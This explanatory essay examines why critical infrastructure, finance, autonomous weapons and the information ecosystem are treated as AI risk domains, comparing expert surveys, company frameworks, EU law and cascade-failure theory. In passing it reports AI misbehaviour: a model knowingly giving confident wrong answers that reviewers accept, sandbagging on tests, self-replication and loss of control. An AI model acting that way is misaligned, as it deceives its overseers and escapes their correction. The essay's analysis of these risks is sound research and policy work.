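# Four societal risk domains for AI: critical infrastructure, finance, autonomous weapons and information, and how they are chosen

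## The four domains and the ways AI can fail in them

Researchers and officials often single out four areas where artificial intelligence (AI) could harm a whole society: critical infrastructure, the financial system, autonomous weapons and the information ecosystem. The grouping is based on the claim that an AI failure in one of these areas spreads further and faster than the same failure would elsewhere. A bad forecast by a grocer's ordering software makes one shop throw away some milk, but an equally bad forecast by the software that decides which power stations run could black out a region.

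The claim is plausible but hard to check. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, found especially little evidence on the harms that arise where AI interacts with larger systems, and gave finance as one example. Whether the claim holds also depends largely on how "domain" and "failure" are defined, and people use both words loosely.

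### What the four names cover

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose disruption endangers public safety or the economy. Many laws also count banks as critical infrastructure, but it makes sense to treat finance separately because trouble there spreads more through prices and confidence than through physical networks. For example, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes electric utilities that use AI to forecast demand and to choose which equipment needs attention first. One expert in the article said most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did, which limits how much they hand over to it.

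The financial system includes markets, banks, insurers, payment networks and the technology firms they depend on. One everyday use of AI in finance is flagging suspicious card payments. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they already used AI, up from 58% in the 2022 survey. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), describes AI as fast becoming part of the structure of global finance.

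An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much military AI falls outside that definition, including the uses in logistics, cyberwarfare, communications and training that Maas (2023) mentions. A routine example is the decision-support system, which analyses intelligence and gives commanders recommendations (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). It is not an autonomous weapon because the commander still decides, but in practice the distinction becomes less clear once recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them.

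The information ecosystem is the people, media, platforms, search engines and AI assistants through which a society learns what is happening. In a news feed, for example, an AI ranking algorithm chooses which posts come first.

The four domains are different kinds of thing. Infrastructure and finance are sectors that existed long before AI and have owners and regulators whom a government can summon. Autonomous weapons are a technology, and the domain would not exist without the software that picks the targets. The information ecosystem is a social environment that nobody runs and nearly everyone belongs to. These differences make the domains hard to compare, since asking whether AI is more dangerous in finance or in autonomous weapons means comparing an industry with a product. They also mean that one event can belong to two domains. For example, a faked announcement that lowers a bank's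 share price is a failure of both the information ecosystem and the financial system.

### Three ways in

AI can enter any of these domains as a component of its systems, as a tool for attackers, or as a service from a supplier on which many organisations depend. A domain that looks safe in one of these respects may be highly vulnerable in another.

Operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, gives the clearest picture of AI as a working part of a system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into levels 0 to 5. Sensors and actuators at level 0 supply data.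 At level 1, some modern controllers run small predictive models to spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. Supervisory systems at level 2 use AI to warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble. At level 3, AI predicts maintenance needs for the whole site and recommends actions. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in the business networks at levels 4 and 5.

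A wrong output at level 1 of that stack can move a physical device. At level 5 it is more likely to end up in a document or a plan, where somebody has a chance to catch it.

Some of the risks on CISA's list have little to do with dramatic malfunction: a model becomes outdated as the plant changes, false alarms tire and distract operators, and operators who rely on the AI lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The loss of skill seems the worst of these, because it weakens the safeguard everyone counts on when the software fails.

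Attackers can use AI to harm organizations that use none themselves. A water company with no AI on its network still has software flaws that an attacker can use AI to look for. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development as the ways people can misuse civilian AI to threaten international security. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

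Whether this favours attackers overall is disputed. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the financial system, argues that it does, because a defender must cover everything while an attacker needs only one weak point. Bengio and colleagues left the question open. The asymmetry Danielsson describes is real but older than AI. AI reduces the effort of searching for weak points, which also helps defenders if they search their own systems first and can repair what they find.

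The supplier route is less visible. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) breaks the supply chain for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and the applications people use. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, judged that the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated and that a few firms also control cloud services. In practice, many banks must either rent a large model from an outside provider or go without. If a provider goes down, its customers all lose the service at once through no fault of their own, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

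In October 2025 the Board found that financial institutions appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions. But it also cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This association suggests that traders had come to rely on a chatbot that no financial regulator had approved as market infrastructure.

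A single AI model can fill all three roles. The same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) may help a utility's engineers, help an intruder write malicious code, and be built into the software of thousands of other firms. Such models increasingly work as AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier when they malfunction, because people have less opportunity to intervene before the harm is done.

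### Accident, misuse, wrong goal, bad combination

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what result. For example, a criminal group might use an AI model to find a flaw in a water company's remote-access software, get in, and stop the pumps. Unlike broad claims such as "AI might fail in finance" or "AI endangers the water supply," this description helps the company know where to look for weaknesses.

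The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a formula from national security work for the same purpose:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their goals and their capabilities. Vulnerability is the weakness that allows an attack or an accident. Risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Naming a domain gives some information about consequence and perhaps about vulnerability, but none about threat.

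*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the causes of harm from AI into mistakes, misuse, misalignment and structural risks.

A mistake, or accident, is harm that an AI system causes without recognising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. Somebody might generate false news reports about a bank to start a run on it, a possibility that the Financial Stability Board takes seriously.

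Failures in which an AI pursues an unintended goal are harder to identify. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of social media companies that built algorithms to recommend engaging content. The algorithms did what their designers specified, but engagement was the wrong goal, because conspiracy theories and hate speech turned out to be very engaging. The algorithms recommended them heavily, and the companies have been patching the results ever since.

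Shah and colleagues would probably not call that misalignment. They reserve the word for a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that human reviewers accept, even though the system has the information to tell that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, though, so the boundary is unclear. HSToday, a homeland security publication, classifies the effect of these feed algorithms on political polarisation as a structural risk instead. Since the same case can reasonably be classified in at least two ways, it would be a mistake to read too much into any count of failures by type.

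Structural harm comes from the combined actions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. Suppose several investment firms use models with similar designs and training data. Prices fall, and each model reasonably recommends selling. The combined selling drives prices down further, even though an inspection of any single model would find no fault.

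This is close to what economists mean by systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts are connected and not only because one part is bad. The term causes a lot of confusion in writing about AI because writers define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that follow from the widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on jobs. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model that helped one person build a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk even if no connected system failed. The economists' definition is the one that matters for questions about how failures spread.

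The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Testing catches many accidents but does little against a determined attacker, and improving a single model will not stop several sound models from selling at once. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes and structural risks from the scope of their paper. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and that structural risks call for new norms and institutions that an AI developer cannot supply alone. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they define severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity. A three-day blackout across one region would hardly meet that definition, but it would certainly be a failure of critical infrastructure, so their low ranking of mistakes does not carry over to the four domains.

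### Where the grouping comes from

Much of this list appeared in 2021, when Arnold and Toner warned about accidents as machine learning spread to areas ranging from "cars and planes to financial markets, power plants, hospitals, and weapons platforms". They left deliberate misuse aside and sorted accidents into three types. In a robustness failure, unexpected input makes the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designers intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

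They illustrated these with invented scenarios, most of which they modelled on real incidents. Two involve the same fictional program, OptiVolt, which starts and stops a utility's power plants according to expected profit. In the first, a robustness failure, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed. Within seconds OptiVolt shuts down several large plants, and the region loses power. The utility then changes the program to discard obviously wrong data. A year later, during a heat wave, the new version runs the plants so hard to profit from high prices that it wears out dozens of turbines, causing another blackout. This is a specification failure: the program's objective left out wear and tear, which the earlier fix did not address.

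Arnold and Toner's military scenario shows how causes combine. A missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a salvo of missiles and launches interceptors automatically. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order retaliation. The first error is an accident, but the deaths also result from radar that works properly and commanders who follow a recognisable logic. Arnold and Toner based the scenario partly on a real Cold War false alarm in which a human officer did not believe the computer's warning. Because the scenario is invented, it can show only that such a chain of events is conceivable, not how likely it is.

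The 2021 list omits the information ecosystem. Arnold and Toner put news feed ranking among the "seemingly lower-stakes" uses of AI, although they mention in the same brief that recommendation algorithms had contributed to violence.

Other classifications group these risks differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers pollution of the information ecosystem, and another covers autonomous weapons along with cyberattacks and other means of mass harm. Neither finance nor infrastructure has its own domain or subdomain. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) places financial instability under the economy, with inequality and upheaval in the labour market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause, so infrastructure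 appears both as a target of misuse and as a place where failures spread unintentionally from system to system.

Sorting problems by cause suits the people who build AI, because it groups those that share a technical remedy. A central bank or an electricity regulator oversees a particular domain, so a list of domains is more useful to it. No single official document defines these four domains, and expert surveys and legal lists of critical sectors draw the boundaries differently. Hospitals, which Arnold and Toner named alongside power plants, fall within the four only if they are counted as infrastructure.

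## How experts, laws and AI companies choose risk domains

People draw up lists of risk domains for different purposes, and the purpose largely determines what they include. Survey researchers average expert opinions. An AI company screens the capabilities of its own models, a legislature lists activities it has the power to regulate, and other researchers collect the dangers described in papers and scenarios. None of these methods alone produces the list of infrastructure, finance, autonomous weapons and information.

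### Expert opinion

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to respond to good arguments without deferring to well-known colleagues. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

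The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT *AI Risk Repository*. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to the risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers ranked the sectors by a weighted average of their vulnerability scores across all the risks.

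The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. It considered the information sector most exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy, national security to cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous AI capabilities, and finance to fraud, security flaws in AI systems and failures of those systems. One panellist argued that AI is deeply embedded in these sectors' critical decisions and that "failures have immediate, large-scale consequences". The usual argument for choosing the four domains is similar.

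Infrastructure is the only one of the four domains missing from the top three, largely because of how the survey groups industries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts utilities and transport in the same sector as warehouses and shops, and puts telecommunications and data processing in the information sector, which also includes film studios. Each sector has a single score, so electricity companies share theirs with shops. In their written results, Saeri and colleagues name "Trade, Transportation, and Utilities" neither among the most vulnerable sectors nor among the least vulnerable, which include hotels, farming and the arts. They also report that experts disagreed most about the sectors in the middle. The survey did not ask experts about the power grid separately, so its results are not evidence that they consider the grid safe.

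Averaging across all 24 risks also lowers infrastructure's ranking. Suppose a panel gave one sector a 5 for four risks and a 2 for the other twenty. Its simple average would be 2.5, lower than that of a sector given a 3 for every risk. Toxic content and the devaluation of creative work pose little risk to a water company, but a successful cyberattack could be disastrous. A ranking by average vulnerability favours sectors exposed to many risks, whereas anyone worried about a society-wide failure would want to know the worst risk each sector faces.

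A deeper problem with using the ranking to choose domains is that it may reflect harm to each sector rather than to society. The study defined vulnerability as exposure (how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI) together with sensitivity (how much the hazard would harm that actor). If the experts applied this definition to sectors, they were rating the sector's own losses. A power cut costs the utility some revenue, but its customers may lose heating, water and phone service. The customers' losses matter far more when choosing the domains where failure does most harm to society.

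The mismatch is worse for autonomous weapons. "National security" in the survey means the armed forces, including their offices, networks and supply depots. Armed forces may well be vulnerable to AI, but an autonomous weapon mainly endangers the people it attacks, who may be civilians. The survey covers the weapons themselves in a separate risk category, which also includes malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts gave this category a 21% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. When each expert named up to three top concerns, 26.8% picked this category, more than picked any other. These figures show serious concern about AI as a weapon, but they don't separate out concern about autonomous weapons.

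In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports why Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, thinks "weapons and cyberattacks" ranked high. AI is good at coding, and most modern infrastructure depends on software, so attackers have many targets. If he is right, some of the concern recorded in that category was about infrastructure.

The severity ratings have their own weaknesses. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, published a scale covering ten kinds of harm and told experts to use the highest level that applied. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy all count as "catastrophic". A blackout across several cities is "severe", one level lower, and becomes catastrophic only when it covers something like a continent. A financial crash can therefore reach the top level much more easily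 than a blackout. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also pointed out that a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no additional measures are taken, and it gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with "pragmatic" measures. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly, with a threshold of 800 million deaths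 in one case. The comparison doesn't show that the panel was wrong, but it would be rash to treat its percentages as measured frequencies.

For choosing domains, the ranking of the risks matters more than their absolute scores, but the ranking is uncertain too. The five most severe risks had mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, so a slightly different panel could easily have put them in another order.

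About 79% of the panel's experts whose region is known came from North America or Europe, and more than two-thirds of those who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on data collection or analysis. MIT also mentions practitioners from financial services among the participants. People who work in or near banks can probably picture a bank's failure more vividly than a pumping station's. None of this discredits the high score for finance, which has plenty of other support.

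### What an AI company screens for

AI companies start from what their models can do. A developer has to decide which capabilities to test before it releases a model, and it has no use for a list of economic sectors unless the list helps with that decision. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability gets priority if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: there is a believable path from the capability to severe harm.
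- Measurable: the company can test how far a model has the capability.
- Severe: the full framework document sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm comes at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

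Three groups of capabilities met OpenAI's criteria for full tracking in April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several others into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet consider ready for full tracking. These include nuclear and radiological risks, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

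Hardly any of the four domains would pass these tests in its own right. Infrastructure and part of finance are covered indirectly, because a model that is good at hacking could help someone attack a power company or a bank's computers. Simultaneous selling by firms with similar models fails on measurability, because testing any one model would not reveal it. It may also fail on novelty, since traders were rushing to sell at the same time long before AI. An autonomous weapon is a product, often built around a small specialised model, and testing a general-purpose chatbot is a poor way to find out whether the weapon hits the right target.

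OpenAI's first version of the framework, from December 2023, covered the information ecosystem by tracking persuasion, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI removed persuasion in the 2025 revision and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

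The announcement does not explain which test persuasion failed. The most likely ones are measurability and speed, since changes in what a population believes take time and have many causes. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. The two companies build similar technology but disagreed about whether the information domain deserves this kind of attention.

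Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a company that needs a clear point at which to add safeguards. But using this requirement to identify the greatest dangers favours risks that already have a test. The company also writes the tests and decides which capabilities pass, so outsiders have good reason to compare its list with others.

### What European law covers

The European Union has several legal lists that bear on the question, and they select quite different things.

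Annex III of the AI Act (2024) groups high-risk uses of AI into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with democratic processes. The main concern in most of these areas is that an AI system might treat someone unfairly or unsafely in a decision that matters to them.

Infrastructure fits the list well, since the annex covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its coverage of finance is much narrower. It classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance as high-risk, but it omits trading algorithms, even though a fault in one could affect millions of people. For the information ecosystem, the annex includes AI intended to influence how people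 vote, but it has no general entry for news feeds or chatbots that answer questions about current events.

The European Commission can add new uses to Annex III of the EU AI Act, but only within the eight existing areas. It must weigh, among other things, how many people a use could harm, how much they depend on the result and how easily that result can be reversed. To add a new area, such as financial stability, the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act.

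The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption exists because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and because, according to the Act's preamble, public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force, so it does not imply that military AI is safe.

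The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models differently. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the Act, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

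The Code therefore includes persuasion again, under another name. It also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including high speed, a tendency to set off chain reactions, and damage that is difficult to reverse. A financial panic fits this description well, yet finance is not among the four specified risks, probably because the Code is written for model developers, who can do little about how banks are connected. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which could include risks to finance and infrastructure, but their inclusion is not guaranteed.

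The NIS2 directive (2022), the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, selects sectors whose services society cannot easily do without. It lists eleven sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business IT services, public administration and space. A second list, of "other critical sectors", includes food, chemicals, research and digital providers such as search engines and social networks.

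Infrastructure and finance rank highest under this method. Search engines and social networks are one tier down, and news organisations are not listed. Defence bodies are again outside the law's scope. NIS2 normally applies to medium-sized and large organisations, but it also covers a smaller one if, for instance, it is a country's only provider of an essential service. That exception is useful for anyone choosing risk domains, because the number of people who depend on an organisation can matter more than its size. The directive imposes duties on operators whether or not they use AI, so a sector's inclusion is evidence that it matters but little evidence of how AI might make it fail.

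### What researchers write about

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws 13 categories from a review of 86 papers, including control, democracy, the economy, the environment, information, power, security and warfare. The information and warfare categories roughly match two of the four domains, information and autonomous weapons, although the warfare category is mostly about weapons of mass destruction. Infrastructure and finance don't have their own categories.

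A literature review like this measures what researchers write about. It can identify a danger that no regulator is responsible for, such as harm to animals, which is also among the 13. But a danger that appears in forty papers is not necessarily worse than one that appears in four, because researchers cite each other and write about topics already being discussed.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, used scenarios instead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which it published, reviews 40 accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system. It sorts loss of control by severity and by persistence, or how hard it would be to end, and recommends attention to where people deploy AI, what it can do there and what they permit it to do. It draws three high-stakes settings from the scenarios: critical infrastructure, the military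 and AI research itself.

Choosing domains from scenarios provides a story about how the harm happens in each setting, which is most of what a threat model needs. But scenario writers choose settings where an AI system could do dramatic damage, so they favor a power grid or a missile system over a slow decline in the quality of news. Finance, by contrast, is missing because a market can crash without any firm losing control of its software.

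### The results side by side

| Method | Critical infrastructure | Financial system | Autonomous weapons | Information ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey (Saeri and colleagues) | Split between sectors; only telecommunications is in the top three | In the top three | Only within wider categories | In the top three |
| Company criteria (OpenAI) | Only as a target of cyberattacks | Only as a target of cyberattacks | No | No; persuasion moved elsewhere |
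| AI Act, Annex III | Yes | Credit scoring and some insurance | Outside the Act | Influence on voting |
| Code of Practice | Mainly through cyber offence | Not specified | Outside the Act | Harmful manipulation |
| NIS2 directive | Yes | Yes | Defence bodies are outside its scope | Partly, in the second list |
| Literature taxonomy | No separate category | Part of the economy | Part of warfare | Yes |
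| Apollo Research's scenarios | Yes | No | Part of the military | No |

No row contains all four domains, and no domain has a clear "yes" in every row. Infrastructure has the broadest support. The survey and NIS2 support including finance, and the survey and the literature support including information. The case for listing autonomous weapons separately is the weakest, because every method that includes them puts them in a broader category, such as warfare or the armed forces. But the laws leave them out because they fall outside the laws' jurisdiction, so the number of methods that include them is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

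The rows are not independent either. The survey took its risks from the MIT repository, which summarises earlier frameworks, and Slattery also co-wrote the literature taxonomy. When two of these methods agree, it may be partly because they draw on the same literature.

### Objections to the four

The most serious omission is probably engineered pandemics. OpenAI and the Code of Practice both give biological weapons priority, and a pandemic could kill more people than almost any blackout or market crash. There is still good reason to study pandemics separately. They spread by infection rather than through a system that AI helps to run, and the precautions, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA, have little in common with those for power grids or banks. But leaving pandemics out means that the four domains are at most the places where a failure would do the most harm by spreading through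 systems that people rely on every day, not the places where AI could do the most harm of any kind.

Health care is harder to leave out. NIS2 lists it alongside energy, and the panel of Saeri and colleagues rated it highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. If hundreds of hospitals depend on the same diagnostic model, one faulty update could harm patients in all of them on the same day. The argument that medical errors usually harm one patient at a time and do not cause errors in other hospitals was more convincing when hospitals bought their software separately. It seems better to count hospitals as critical infrastructure, as many laws do, than to argue that they matter less.

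Two of the lists, OpenAI's and Apollo Research's, include AI research. The worry is that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on a flaw, or speed up development until people can no longer check the results. Such a flaw could then reach infrastructure, finance, the military and the information ecosystem at once, through models that all of them use. AI research is arguably a source of failures in these four domains rather than a domain of the same kind. AI laboratories still need as much attention, because a water company, for example, can do little about a defect that was in a model before the company bought it.

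The experts put concentration of power among the five most severe risks, with an 18% chance of catastrophic harm, or 11% after pragmatic measures. But it doesn't fit naturally in a list of domains where things fail, because if a few companies or governments use AI to gain control of most of the economy, every system involved may be working as its owners intended. People who fear this outcome most will reasonably find the idea of "failure domains" too narrow.

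Their complaint is part of a broader one, that these ways of choosing domains favour sudden harms over gradual ones. OpenAI's last test favours sudden harms, the Code of Practice counts speed as a sign of systemic risk, and the survey covered only the next five years. Saeri and colleagues warned that experts may find it easier to imagine security disasters than gradual social change of the same severity. Even so, the estimated chance of catastrophe under pragmatic measures stayed above 10% for environmental harm and for unemployment with rising inequality, but not for AI misalignment.

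The argument for putting fast harms first is that people have time to notice slow ones and change course. People can also try to measure how fast a failure spreads, which makes speed a useful basis for comparison. But time helps only if people agree that there is a problem and are able to act on it, and a gradual loss of trust in all sources of news could make both harder. Of the four domains, failures spread most slowly in the information ecosystem, so a strict rule about speed would remove it, as OpenAI's revision in effect did.

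Some critics would scrap lists of sectors and look at capabilities instead. A single model with strong hacking capabilities threatens water companies, banks and newspapers, so restricting it could protect all three, while a sector-by-sector approach would repeat much of the same work for each. Focusing on capabilities works when the danger comes from a few powerful models whose developers cooperate, but it doesn't address a trading firm's badly designed algorithm or a model that anyone can download and its developer can no longer restrict. Bank supervisors also cannot wait for every AI company to get its safeguards right.

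In the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a list of capabilities mostly covers the threat, while a list of sectors mostly covers vulnerability and consequence. Assessing the risk to a waterworks, for example, requires knowing whether a model can write malicious code and also whether staff can run the pumps by hand.

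## What makes a failure spread

Suppose the pumps at ten waterworks stop on the same morning. One explanation is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. The first plant stops, its neighbours pump harder to make up the supply, and the extra load shuts down their pumps too. Another is a common-mode failure, in which one defect stops all ten plants because they run the same control software, without any plant affecting another.

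In a cascade, one failure causes others, though people often use the word for any large simultaneous breakdown. A better test than timing is whether the other failures would still have happened if somebody had prevented the first. If an overload spread from one plant to nine others, preventing the first failure would have kept the nine running. If all ten plants had the same software defect, the nine would have failed anyway. Closing the valves between the plants contains an overload, and giving half of them different software limits the defect, but neither remedy helps with the other problem.

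### How a cascade grows

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Each failure causes R further failures on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. R is the reproduction number. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, and at R = 0.95 it is 20. An extra connection that does little harm in one system can therefore be disastrous in another where R is already close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.54 adds less than a fifth of a failure to the expected total, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 80.

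The average is also a poor guide to a typical incident. Suppose each component has many neighbours and each neighbour has a small chance of failing, so the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution. At R = 0.95, about 39% of first failures then cause no others, and the average of 20 comes from a few very long cascades. A company that has seen only small incidents may therefore be much more likely to have a large one than it would expect from its records.

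When R is above 1, the expected number of failures grows at every step. Some cascades still die out by chance (about 42% at R = 1.5, under the same assumptions), but the rest continue until somebody stops them or nothing is left to fail.

The damage a spreading failure does before it is stopped depends on how long each step takes and on the intervention time, which is how long people or safeguards need to notice the failure and stop it spreading. At R = 1.5, with one-minute steps and a ten-minute intervention time, the expected total is about 171 failures. Cutting the intervention time to five minutes reduces the total to about 21. If each step took an hour, a ten-minute intervention time would prevent every failure after the first. Software can shorten the steps without changing R, while the people on duty react no faster than before. This is probably the best general reason to worry about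 automation in the four domains.

These figures illustrate the model and do not describe any real system. In the model, R stays constant, but a real cascade leaves fewer components to reach as it spreads, and people change their behaviour once they notice it. The model leaves out the pattern of connections, so it cannot represent a hub with a thousand customers or a component that fails only when two of its suppliers do. It also leaves out repairs and counts every failure equally, whether the failure closes a hospital or a billing office.

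### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two properties that leave operators of some systems little chance to intervene. Complex interaction means parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means the connections are so direct and fast that there is little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. In the branching model, tight coupling shortens the steps, and complex interaction lengthens the intervention time because operators first have to work out what is going on.

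A system can have one property without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of tight coupling with simple interactions. Its failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to contain. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear power plants have both properties, and Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were rare but inevitable.

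His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Together, the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. A newcomer to the control room worked out the problem about two hours into the accident.

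Perrow argued that extra alarms and backups can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems with the most catastrophic potential.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" replied that some dangerous systems run for years with very few accidents. They examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and credited their safety to constant training, learning from near misses, backups, and managers who put safety first. If they are right, a well-run organisation can manage tight coupling.

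Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticized both Perrow and his critics. They pointed out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. On this view, the reply to Perrow relies on systems without the properties that worried him. The argument is convincing for air traffic control but less so for electricity grids, which must match supply to demand from moment to moment.

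They object that Perrow treated backups as the only engineering remedy. They accept that backups can backfire. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its connections, and none of these necessarily adds complexity.

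The historical record supports a modest version of Perrow's theory. *Accidents, Normal* supports the theory but does not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters as the inevitable accidents he described, because all of them involved large, avoidable human mistakes. Tight coupling still explains why such mistakes are hard to contain, whatever caused them. The entry also suggests that global financial markets might belong on the list of risky systems.

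Perrow noticed that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central and local control at once, which a single organisation can hardly provide, even with better training. Control has to be central because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system in time, but it also has to be local because only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

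### Networks that depend on each other

The pattern of connections can change how a system collapses, as well as how fast. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. In its example, the stations in a power network need computers in a communication network to control them, and those computers need electricity from the stations.

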